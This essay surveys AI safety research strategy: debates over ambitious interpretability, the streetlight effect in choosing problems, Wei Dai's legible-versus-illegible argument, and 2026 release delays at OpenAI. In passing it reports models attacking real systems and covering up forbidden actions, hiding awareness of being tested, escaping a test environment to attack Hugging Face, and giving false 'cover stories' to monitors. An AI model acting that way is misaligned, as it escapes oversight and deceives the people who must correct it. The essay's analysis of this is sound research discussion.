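Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of his reasons is that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on, as a debugger helps a programmer find out why a program failed. This would matter most when behaviour fits two explanations equally well. For example, a model that behaves well because it is aligned may give the same answers as one that behaves well because it expects a test.

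Gao also disputes that the work has stalled, because researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful accounts of the "circuits" that models use for particular tasks, including in models that Gao's team trained with most of their connections removed. Nanda's team had already considered models designed to be easy to interpret and saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. One reader of Gao's post disliked arguments about how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible. Another was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches and hoped both would keep publishing.

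Ngo had a more basic objection to DeepMind's reasoning. He argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and that asking for results within ten years might rule out such work. A critic replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental improvements, and that not everyone believes survival depends on a theory of intelligence. Nanda's team allows for curiosity, but recommends about two weeks of free exploration before looking for a task that could show whether an insight is real. That seems short for a discovery like Newton's, but a funder has no reliable way to distinguish a researcher who will make one from someone who has spent years on a dead end.

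The prospects for full understanding improved in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which he had helped to find. Researchers had taken a famous neuron in an image model for an arbitrary mixture because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons grow by association, like one in a language model that responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

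Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) collects the reactions, which ranged from comparisons with the greatest papers in deep learning to interpretability researchers calling the work fine. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed. Researchers could also know what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

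Cammarata suggests that a whole neural network may be easier to understand than the part people care about. Each neuron that researchers explain narrows the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. "Deception" may be a crude label for many smaller mechanisms, which nobody would identify by searching for deception alone. If this is right, building a lie detector without first understanding the whole network is the harder route. Cammarata also suggests that full understanding might be most of what the field needs, but calls this idea highly speculative.

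A first test came a month later, when *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applied basic research on neurons to practical safety tasks of the kind Nanda's team recommends as proxies. Single neurons were generally better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for altering models' behaviour, and they helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The paper also found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

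### Anthropic's shift to nearer goals

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had moved from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult to reach, and the company had more urgent uses for the team.

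One present-day problem is finding out why models misbehave. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and an investigator needs to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is detecting problems that no longer appear in models' written reasoning. Developers have relied on reading this reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

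The team has a promising tool for this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must have carried much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

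This work depends less on the prerequisite argument than RLHF did. A monitor that catches a misbehaving model next year is useful even if nothing about it carries over to superintelligence. Gao and Cammarata can still dispute whether this work will be enough. A translator trained on today's models might miss whatever a stronger model represents in a new way, and nobody would know what it had missed without a fuller account of the mechanism. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but the complete account it used to pursue now depends more on researchers elsewhere.

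## Whether researchers choose problems because they are easy

When a team gives up a very hard goal for nearer ones, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did, critics may suspect that it moved because the new work was easier. They often make the point with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The streetlight effect means searching where it is easy to search instead of where the answer is likely to be.

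### When the light is a good place to look

Searching under the light can make sense even if the keys are probably elsewhere. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he dropped his keys under the light and a 90% chance that he dropped them in the dark park. An hour's search under the light has an 80% chance of finding them if they are there, while an hour's search in the park has only a 5% chance if they are there. An hour under the light therefore has an 8% chance of success (0.1 × 0.8) and an hour in the park has a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05), so he should start under the light.

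If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are under the light falls to about 2%. A second hour there would have a less than 2% chance of finding them, compared with nearly 5% for an hour in the park, so he should move. The drunk man's mistake is staying under the light when he already knows the keys are in the park.

The fact that a researcher chose an easy problem doesn't show that they chose it because it was easy. A better test is whether they can explain how a result would bear on the hard problem, and would stop if someone showed that it had no bearing. UK AISI's theorists meet the first condition when they work on debate, because a proof would fill a particular gap in the argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's interpretability team seems to have met the second when it turned away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing results in its own tests.

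The test can fail, since a clever person can invent a connection between almost any result and almost any goal. It works better if researchers say in advance which findings would make them stop.

### How easy work comes to fill a field

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most people in AI safety are searching under the streetlight, working on easy problems instead of ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He took this conclusion as given in the post, referring readers to earlier criticisms of particular agendas, and tried to explain how the field came to work this way.

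His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on an alignment problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's output is easy to see, but whether it makes human survival more likely is very hard to measure.

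Grant renewals can quickly shift a field toward easy problems. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year funders renew the grants of one in five people on hard problems and four in five on easy ones. After two years, only 2 people would be left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. This could happen even if none of the researchers preferred easy work and the funders judged every application honestly.

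Wentworth acknowledges that the field would also be full of easy problems if those were the right ones to work on. The popularity of easy problems is therefore weak evidence of bad priorities, and also weak evidence that those problems matter.

The example may be unfair to both newcomers' research topics. One reader thought Wentworth was far too confident that Bob's work on debate was useless, because the theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge concern the worst case and do not rule out a patchwork of imperfect methods. Alice may also have given up too soon, since in Wu's model of problems of unknown difficulty, early failure on a hard problem is weak evidence about whether the approach is sound.

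Wentworth also applies his selection argument to companies. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI needs a safety strategy and consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other holds views that could, with some effort, be read as permitting racing. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than the original. This part of the argument has been less controversial. Even a reviewer who thought the post did more harm than good agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

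### Turning away from a blank wall

Selection doesn't explain why newcomers seem to drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. Wentworth proposes a "flinching away" model to explain this. A third newcomer, Carol, is studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, and notices that the system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If it did, people might never see that anything had gone wrong, so they couldn't learn from the failure or train the system to avoid it. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier.

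Carol may justify her choice of problem afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty and saying that the problem is impossible without it. She may also say that an easier version is still useful progress, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her choice is justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

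Readers disagreed about whether researchers choose problems because they are easy. One pointed out that people in the field gain respect by finding new difficulties, which gives Carol a reason to stay with the problem. This reader thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. Another said that some years earlier researchers had openly admitted to avoiding the real problems because those were too hard and the researchers had to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work. All three may be right about the people they know, but none described a way to check whether someone had avoided a problem because it was hard.

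The larger difficulty is that someone using the model can explain away any reply. Wentworth writes that someone who flinches will always find another justification, so a researcher who defends their work well looks the same as one who is rationalising. The hostile reviewer called this "armchair psychologizing". But some of Carol's justifications could also be correct. The second is a form of the prerequisite argument, and the third depends on whether AI systems can do alignment research. Finding out why Carol believes them would not show whether either is correct.

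The selection model is easier to test. A funder could record which problems its applicants first chose, ask independent judges to rate each problem's importance, and check whether visible output predicted grant renewal better than importance did.

### Parts of an unknown machine

In the discussion of the post, Wentworth describes the most common defence he hears. When he explains to researchers why their approach falls far short of solving alignment, they usually agree, but say it could be a useful part of a larger solution or a step towards one. He replies that being a useful part of a solution whose details nobody knows is itself hard, and that these researchers haven't done the work to achieve it.

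An engineer who makes a gear before anyone has designed the machine will probably find that it doesn't fit. If ten designs are equally likely and the gear fits only one of them, it has a 10% chance of being useful. This is a good reason to prefer work that would fit many designs. Wentworth uses a similar criterion, asking whether a result is general enough to remain relevant after the rest of the problem has been solved and several other things have changed.

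A theorem about idealised agents, like a monitoring tool, has to fit whatever systems companies eventually build. But this requirement can be too strict, because researchers can't know the final design until someone has worked on the parts, and work on one part sometimes shows what the others must be like.

One of Wentworth's allies made a more moderate case. They accepted that a field can solve hard problems by having many people work on whatever is tractable, and thought the alignment researchers of 2024 would eventually succeed this way. But they objected that it would take a very long time, while alignment has a "cruel deadline". On this view, the dispute depends largely on how soon people will build superintelligence, since a strategy that would work over fifty years is a poor one if there are only five.

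### Physicists, and the streetlights of theory

Wentworth thinks the people least likely to avoid the hard problems are those who can see a way to start on them, and in his experience these are most often physicists. He thinks the work takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't require the degree and has only an undergraduate one himself. He blames the present situation mainly on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which bring in fairly typical science and engineering students. He has tried training people instead and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also like the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they reward one another for progress on the hard problems.

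He later explained that he was thinking more of physicists' knowledge than of their raw intelligence. They know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can often see that a strange problem resembles a familiar one and borrow a method that worked there.

This explanation shows a weakness in the remedy, because someone who knows many methods will make progress where those methods apply, which may not be where the answer is. MIRI had already met this difficulty with the mathematicians it recruited. One critic of Wentworth's post was half tempted to call all theoretical alignment work streetlighting. In this critic's view, theorists appear rigorous because they use toy models, but those models leave out the details that would show whether an approach was working. The critic admitted that this was somewhat unfair, but theorists, like experimenters, should be able to say what their results would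 change about aligning a real system.

The critic also doubted that physicists' success would carry over. Theories in physics are hard to invent but comparatively easy to check, because experiments can test them. Where there are no such experiments, as with string theory, physicists have argued for decades about whether the work is worth funding.

Other readers disagreed about which ability is scarce. One thought the work required a willingness to stay confused for years more than a physicist's training, and mentioned that Einstein took about ten years to develop one early inkling. Another pointed out that if good work can go for years without results, funders would struggle to tell the next Einstein from somebody who is lost. Selection would then remove the patient physicists too, unless funders changed what they reward.

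Even sympathetic theorists had doubts about Wentworth's tone. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work unfair and uninformed, and warned that they would make it harder to win support for theory. A mathematician who works on agent foundations argued more simply that experimental work on current systems is valuable, but that many more people already do it, so an additional researcher now adds more in theory. Because this argument is based on neglectedness, one can accept it without judging anyone's motives.

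### What a healthy field would look like

The hostile reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was "correct prioritization by tractability". This is true when researchers are starting out and try the easier problems first. But Kwa argues that tractability rarely varies by more than a hundredfold, which limits how far it can justify working on less important problems, unless the hard problem is an exception because nobody has any plan for solving it. Wentworth would deny that the core problems are an exception, because he thinks some people do have traction on them, though those who have tried and failed may reasonably disagree.

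Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard. He said that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable, where critics said for years that neural networks only imitated understanding and that making them larger was not progress towards intelligence. Several papers that turned out to be among the most important, including those on GPT-2 and GPT-3, attracted little attention or were unpopular with academics when they appeared. In Gao's view, nobody could have known at the time whether GPT-2 was a first step or a dead end.

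Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular, so newcomers copy it. Gao replied that for a long time the most popular work on capabilities wasn't what succeeded either. This is a fair answer to the claim that a field is doomed when its most popular work is poor. But capabilities researchers could measure whether a larger model performed better, so those who had bet correctly could eventually prove it. Someone with the right idea about aligning superintelligence may be unable to demonstrate it until very late.

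Wentworth also narrowed the post's accusation against the field during the exchange. He said that he didn't count interpretability as part of the problem, and that it might be on course to deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as the field seems to have.

Another reviewer liked the idea of flinching but rejected Wentworth's apparent assumption that alignment researchers must keep facing one given problem. The reviewer thought that people with well-developed taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should aim instead for deep scientific understanding. Curiosity may lead someone into the dark park even if they couldn't say how exploring it would help. Such a person would fail the test of explaining how a result bears on the hard problem, so funders who applied that test to every project would lose some good work. However,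 curiosity also attracts people to elegant but unimportant puzzles, and well-developed taste is easiest to recognise after the work has succeeded.

### How a decent option can stop a search

Groups can neglect the best option even when nobody is lazy or irrational. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed how this happens with a simple model in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In one example, five people choose among five projects, each of which has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone chooses a project, sees the value of every chosen project, and then chooses again. Several people can choose the same project and each receive its full value.

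An unknown project pays 3.6 on average. If everyone knows from the start that a particular project pays 6, someone who tries an unknown one instead gives up 2.4 in the first period for a 20% chance of finding a project that pays 9 more in the second. That chance is worth 1.8 to them, so it is rational to stay with the known project. But it is also worth 1.8 to each of the other four people, so exploring would be worth 9 to the group and cost only 2.4. Each person leaves the exploring to somebody else, so all five stay with the known project and earn 12 each over the two periods. Without the information, they would spread out over all five projects and earn about 14.6 each on average, with a 67% chance of finding one that pays 15.

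The team tested the idea on 180 people, who played 720 rounds of an online game in groups of five, looking for gems hidden behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, and a 20% chance each of hiding a ruby or a diamond. Showing a group the location of a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains it explored by 39 percentage points. When there was a diamond to find, groups shown a ruby were 56% less likely to find it than groups shown nothing, and their earnings fell by about 5%. Showing the location of a topaz had no significant effect. Rivalry weakened the ruby's effect, which disappeared when a mountain could reward only one player.

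Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical research. Tangier disease causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, which drew attention away from others. Scientists found the cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

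In a study of thousands of diseases, those with a middling genetic lead by 2000 were less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The paper's summary reports a difference of 16 percentage points and an average delay of 2.8 years, while its detailed comparison gives 11 points and 1.7 years. To test whether the early leads caused the delay, the team used the fact that genes shared with laboratory mice are cheaper to study and so are often explored first. Diseases for which more of these genes happened to be middling leads also had fewer and later breakthroughs. One reason for caution is that the study's database scores a gene partly by how many sources support its link to a disease, so the scores reflect scientists' attention as well as biology.

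Here, researchers are free-riding on others' exploration rather than shying away from hard problems, so the remedy is different. Recruiting more able people wouldn't help if each of them still did better by following someone else's decent lead. Rewarding people who try something new, even when it fails, might help.

The game is an imperfect comparison for AI safety in two ways. Players knew what a ruby was worth and that diamonds existed, while nobody can yet say whether debate or interpretability is a ruby or a diamond. Players also received the full value of any diamond they found. A researcher who helped prevent a catastrophe would receive only a tiny part of the benefit, while a paper using a popular method brings a salary and a reputation now. This second difference probably makes decent leads more tempting in AI safety than in the game.

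### Why important genes go unstudied

Unlike AI safety, genetics also has a way to measure importance without asking what researchers find interesting. Experiments can scan nearly every human gene at once and show which ones matter for a disease. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, asked whether scientists study the genes that such experiments identify. They used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes to predict how many papers had been published on each gene. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, and 15 features predicted the rankings nearly as well as all 430. Researchers had already suspected that all 15, including a gene's length and how much of its product cells make, affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

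Attention followed importance to some extent. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as sensitivity to damaging mutations, but the gap in attention was about thirteenfold. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, long after better tools had arrived. *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes are substantially different* (2022) describes this as scientists picking "the lowest-hanging fruit" in a difficult and competitive profession.

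Ease and importance are hard to separate. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) reports that highly studied genes tend to be older, active in more tissues and less tolerant of change. These properties can make a gene easier to work on, but a gene that evolution has preserved may also do something essential. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the safety specialists who rated importance and tractability similarly may have noticed a real connection between the two, or may have come to value what they could study.

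A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), found that little-known genes tend to drop out when researchers write up their results. It examined 148 studies that measured gene activity across the genome. Together these studies detected changes in 18,295 genes but named only 161 of them in their titles and abstracts. An abstract has room for only a few genes, so the small number proves little. But the 161 were much better known than the rest, even though the experiments had picked up obscure genes about as often as famous ones.

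Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify avoiding less popular genes. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001 papers on these genes have typically received more citations, though they found no significant link in genome-wide studies. But citations are only part of a career, and Stoeger and colleagues think work on little-known genes may be riskier for junior scientists. They also found that grants meant for exploratory or innovative research reproduced the usual imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the resulting publications. An AI safety funder who wants researchers to move beyond easy problems may therefore need to do more than invite bold proposals. It could, for example, fund several years of work on a specific neglected problem and judge the work by something other than the number of papers.

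## Whether solving well-understood problems can do harm

In November 2025, Wei Dai argued that solving a safety problem that everybody understands can make a catastrophe more likely. This is a more serious complaint about easy problems than the usual one, that working on them wastes time. Dai had warned MIRI in 2013 that promoting its mathematics might backfire. Dai had also often said that more philosophers should work on AI safety, yet felt bad, without knowing why, on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do so. The argument came to Dai later and seemed to explain the feeling.

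### Dai's argument

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it. An illegible problem escapes them because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they recognise seems unsolved. They may well go ahead despite a problem they don't recognise.
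2. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, and some of those could also be catastrophic.
4. Work on legible problems therefore has little value, or even negative value, much like work on making AI more capable.

One of Dai's readers named the first premise the halt assumption.

If the argument is right, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Dai thinks making the problem legible is usually better than attacking it directly. Even a correct solution may never get into a deployed system if the people in charge can't see what it is for.

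The argument also implies that a project can become harmful by succeeding. Suppose a team draws attention to a hidden danger and then starts solving it. Once leaders recognise the danger, each step towards a solution brings deployment closer, while other dangers may still be hidden. Dai thinks the team should then consider working on one of those instead, although its funding and habits will encourage it to stay.

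### Legible to whom?

Formalising a problem may do nothing to make it legible in Dai's sense, because governments can fail to see a problem that mathematicians understand perfectly. Logicians can state the Löbian obstacle in one line, but a minister is unlikely to delay an AI system because of it. Conversely, anyone can see why a chatbot shouldn't help terrorists build a biological weapon, though nobody has a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer.

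Legible problems aren't always important. When a reader asked for examples, Dai suggested that the most legible problem for Elon Musk's company xAI was probably "wokeness" in its models. For most companies, Dai's examples were models helping with terrorism and models saying they want to cause human extinction.

Legible problems are not always tractable, either. Competition between AI companies, for example, is easy to notice but hard to stop. Dai's comparison assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, and one reader objected that they rarely are. Researchers learn most about a danger when they can produce it in an experiment, and a convincing experiment also makes the danger legible. On this view, the best time to work on a problem may be just after leaders have noticed it. More people will be working on it by then, so this holds only if the gain in tractability outweighs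 the loss in neglectedness.

Several readers asked what the illegible problems were. Dai had avoided naming any, because a reader who can't see why a problem matters will probably dismiss the example. A few days later, Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) listed more than 20, many of them philosophical.

One risk is that advanced AI could make large organisations much easier to coordinate, concentrating wealth and power in a few hands. This risk has become fairly easy to recognise, at least for specialists, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues took it seriously as a possible cause of catastrophe. In a later comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai discussed a movement to deal with this and other risks, including manipulation by AI, which was also on the list. He worried that the movement would be overconfident unless it admitted early that some of these problems might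 take decades to solve.

Another item on the list is that "morality is scary". Dai thinks people's moral beliefs often come from competition for status, which can exaggerate arbitrary parts of what they value. An AI system that faithfully pursued those beliefs might do something terrible. No company seems to have delayed a model for this reason. Dai also thinks the risk that AI systems may be bad at philosophy is largely illegible.

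Some readers suspected that such problems were obscure for good reason. If legible problems are generally the important ones, and leaders don't wait for solutions anyway, then Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". The history of the list is some evidence against this, since concentration of power turned out to be worth worrying about. But Dai chose the items, and one person's list can't show how often obscure problems prove important.

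### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the halt assumption. Suppose there is one hidden problem, and deployment will end in catastrophe unless someone has solved it first. Researchers solve it at a steady rate of 10% a year, so the chance that they have done so by year t is

1 − e^(−0.1t)

Safety teams will finish the legible problems in eight years, or in six if more researchers join them. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

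| | Legible problems take 8 years | Legible problems take 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for the legible problems | 55% | 45% |
| Leaders deploy in year 6 regardless, and unsolved legible problems are fatal | 0% | 45% |

The additional researchers do harm if leaders wait, because they take away two years in which someone might have solved the hidden problem. But if leaders deploy in year 6 whatever happens, the same researchers make survival possible.

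The extra work causes a loss of 10 percentage points if leaders will wait and a gain of 45 if they won't. For someone who doesn't know which row is right, it does harm on average only if the chance that leaders will wait is above 82%.

That threshold is lower for less deadly problems. Suppose that leaving the legible problems unsolved would reduce the chance of a good outcome by only a tenth, from 45% to about 41%. Solving these problems would do harm on average if the chance that leaders will wait is above 31%. Dai's argument is therefore most persuasive for faults that would embarrass a company into delaying a release but wouldn't do much damage.

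The calculation also shows why Dai values legibility so highly. If leaders recognised the hidden problem and waited as long as necessary, the chance of solving it in time would rise from 55% to nearly 100%. But there is a 45% chance that nobody has solved it by year 8, and the wait would then average another ten years. Leaders who would delay a product for a few months might not wait that long.

### Did leaders wait?

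Several readers of Dai's argument doubted that leaders would wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

The best evidence for the halt assumption came from OpenAI in August 2026. The company slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a danger. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that an internal policy had already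 committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

The delay was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

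Then OpenAI made progress on the legible problems, and the delay ended. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and four days later its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

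This is close to what Dai described, since success on recognised problems led to earlier deployment. It also improved safety in the ordinary sense, because it is better for a model to refuse to help criminals. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have waited if the new safeguards had failed.

A month later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI scrapped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after announcing the delay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

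These delays lasted weeks, while the calculation depends on leaders waiting for years. The delays were also over faults that the company could test for. Leaders recognise the broader problem that nobody knows how to align much more capable systems, but they have been much less willing to stop for it. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said the field had only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". In his view, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

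Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources had described models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release the strongest models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

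This partly supports the halt assumption, because the companies had not released the models that worried their staff. But they could still use such models themselves. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called "Model 2", but its staff used it heavily for coding and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unreleased OpenAI models had already escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a catastrophe could begin inside a company, delaying public release doesn't give researchers the extra time that Dai's argument assumes.

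One company's restraint may not delay deployment much either. In late February 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). Governments could restrain every company at once, but they have shown little interest in doing so. When the US government delayed some releases in June, investors and executives complained about ad hoc decisions (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A White House meeting with AI executives in September ended with the companies promising to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

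The events of 2026 therefore support a narrower premise, that a company will sometimes wait a few weeks or months to fix a fault it can measure. The first version of the calculation requires much more, 82% confidence that the company will wait for years.

Dai replied to readers who doubted the halt assumption that the argument can be restated for "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", whether or not other legible problems do so. This answers their objection, but the argument then applies to fewer problems. One reader argued that it wouldn't apply to Carlsmith if he helped write the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because that document was mediocre, the reader said, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. When a fault does hold up a release, the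 company has a strong reason to fix it, so an outside researcher who helps probably does less good, and less harm, than it seems.

### Degrees of legibility

Dai admits that dividing problems into legible and illegible is a simplification. Leaders may have heard of a danger without believing it, or believe it without thinking it urgent. In such cases, working on a solution can be a good way to make the problem more legible, because researchers have to build demonstrations and measure failures. A project on a half-recognised problem could delay deployment at first and speed it up only near the end, so there may be no clear moment when its value turns negative.

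Many researchers who work on current AI systems may already agree with Dai's logic but disagree about which problems leaders can recognise. A reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* made this point using a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy an extremely powerful system and asked what technical research done now would improve its alignment plan. The reader took this to mean choosing problems that companies don't yet recognise but will by the time it matters. The work would then be ready when leaders wanted it.

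This plan depends on leaders noticing the problem before they deploy. They seem likely to notice a model that attacks other companies' computers. They are less likely to notice mistakes about what people should value, because those might cause no visible failure until a powerful system had acted on them. Shlegeris's approach is better for problems that leaders would probably notice in time, and Dai's is better for problems they might miss.

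Christiano defends work on human feedback as preparation for supervising stronger systems. Dai would also ask whether, if Christiano is right, some even less legible problems might still be safer and more valuable to work on.

### Good things are good

John Wentworth, who had accused the field of searching under the streetlight, was suspicious of Dai's reasoning, although he thought it was close to his own. In general form, the reasoning is that people shouldn't improve something if others will respond badly to the improvement. Someone could oppose seat belts in the same way, by arguing that drivers will go faster. Wentworth mentioned the standard reply, "good things are good", without fully endorsing it.

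Dai answered that the same reply would justify making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers also want AI to end up both powerful and safe, and their work causes a disaster only if somebody deploys a system too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth saw a difference, because capabilities researchers directly build the dangerous systems, whereas harm from safety work depends much more on other people's decisions. The difference is real but one of degree. It means the case against a piece of safety work needs better evidence about how leaders will respond, and the record of 2026 provides only a little.

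Wentworth worried that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can remove the faults that judges notice while teaching a model to hide the rest. The model then looks safer, and its remaining faults are harder to study.

This would be harmful even if deployment came on the same day, because in the calculation it would lower the yearly rate at which researchers solve the hidden problem. If the rate fell from 10% to 7%, the chance of solving it within six years would fall from 45% to 34%. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes gave a false "cover story" in their written reasoning to satisfy human monitors, which fits the concern. The report doesn't show that human feedback caused this, and other kinds of training also reward a model for seeming to succeed.

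The two arguments lead to different advice. Someone persuaded by Dai's argument might leave a legible problem alone. Someone persuaded only by Wentworth's could still work on it, but would avoid methods that train a model to look good and would check whether faults had disappeared or just become harder to find.

### Warning leaders about problems they can't see

After listing the problems, Dai felt somewhat hopeless about making so many of them legible to the people who needed to understand them. A shortcut came up in a discussion with a reader. Instead of explaining the philosophy behind each problem, one could persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, and that it is dangerous to base deployment decisions only on the ones they can.

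Dai thinks even MIRI's campaign for a halt could be better in this respect, because it concentrates on one danger, takeover by a misaligned AI. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public might conclude there was no more reason to wait, even though many other problems would remain.

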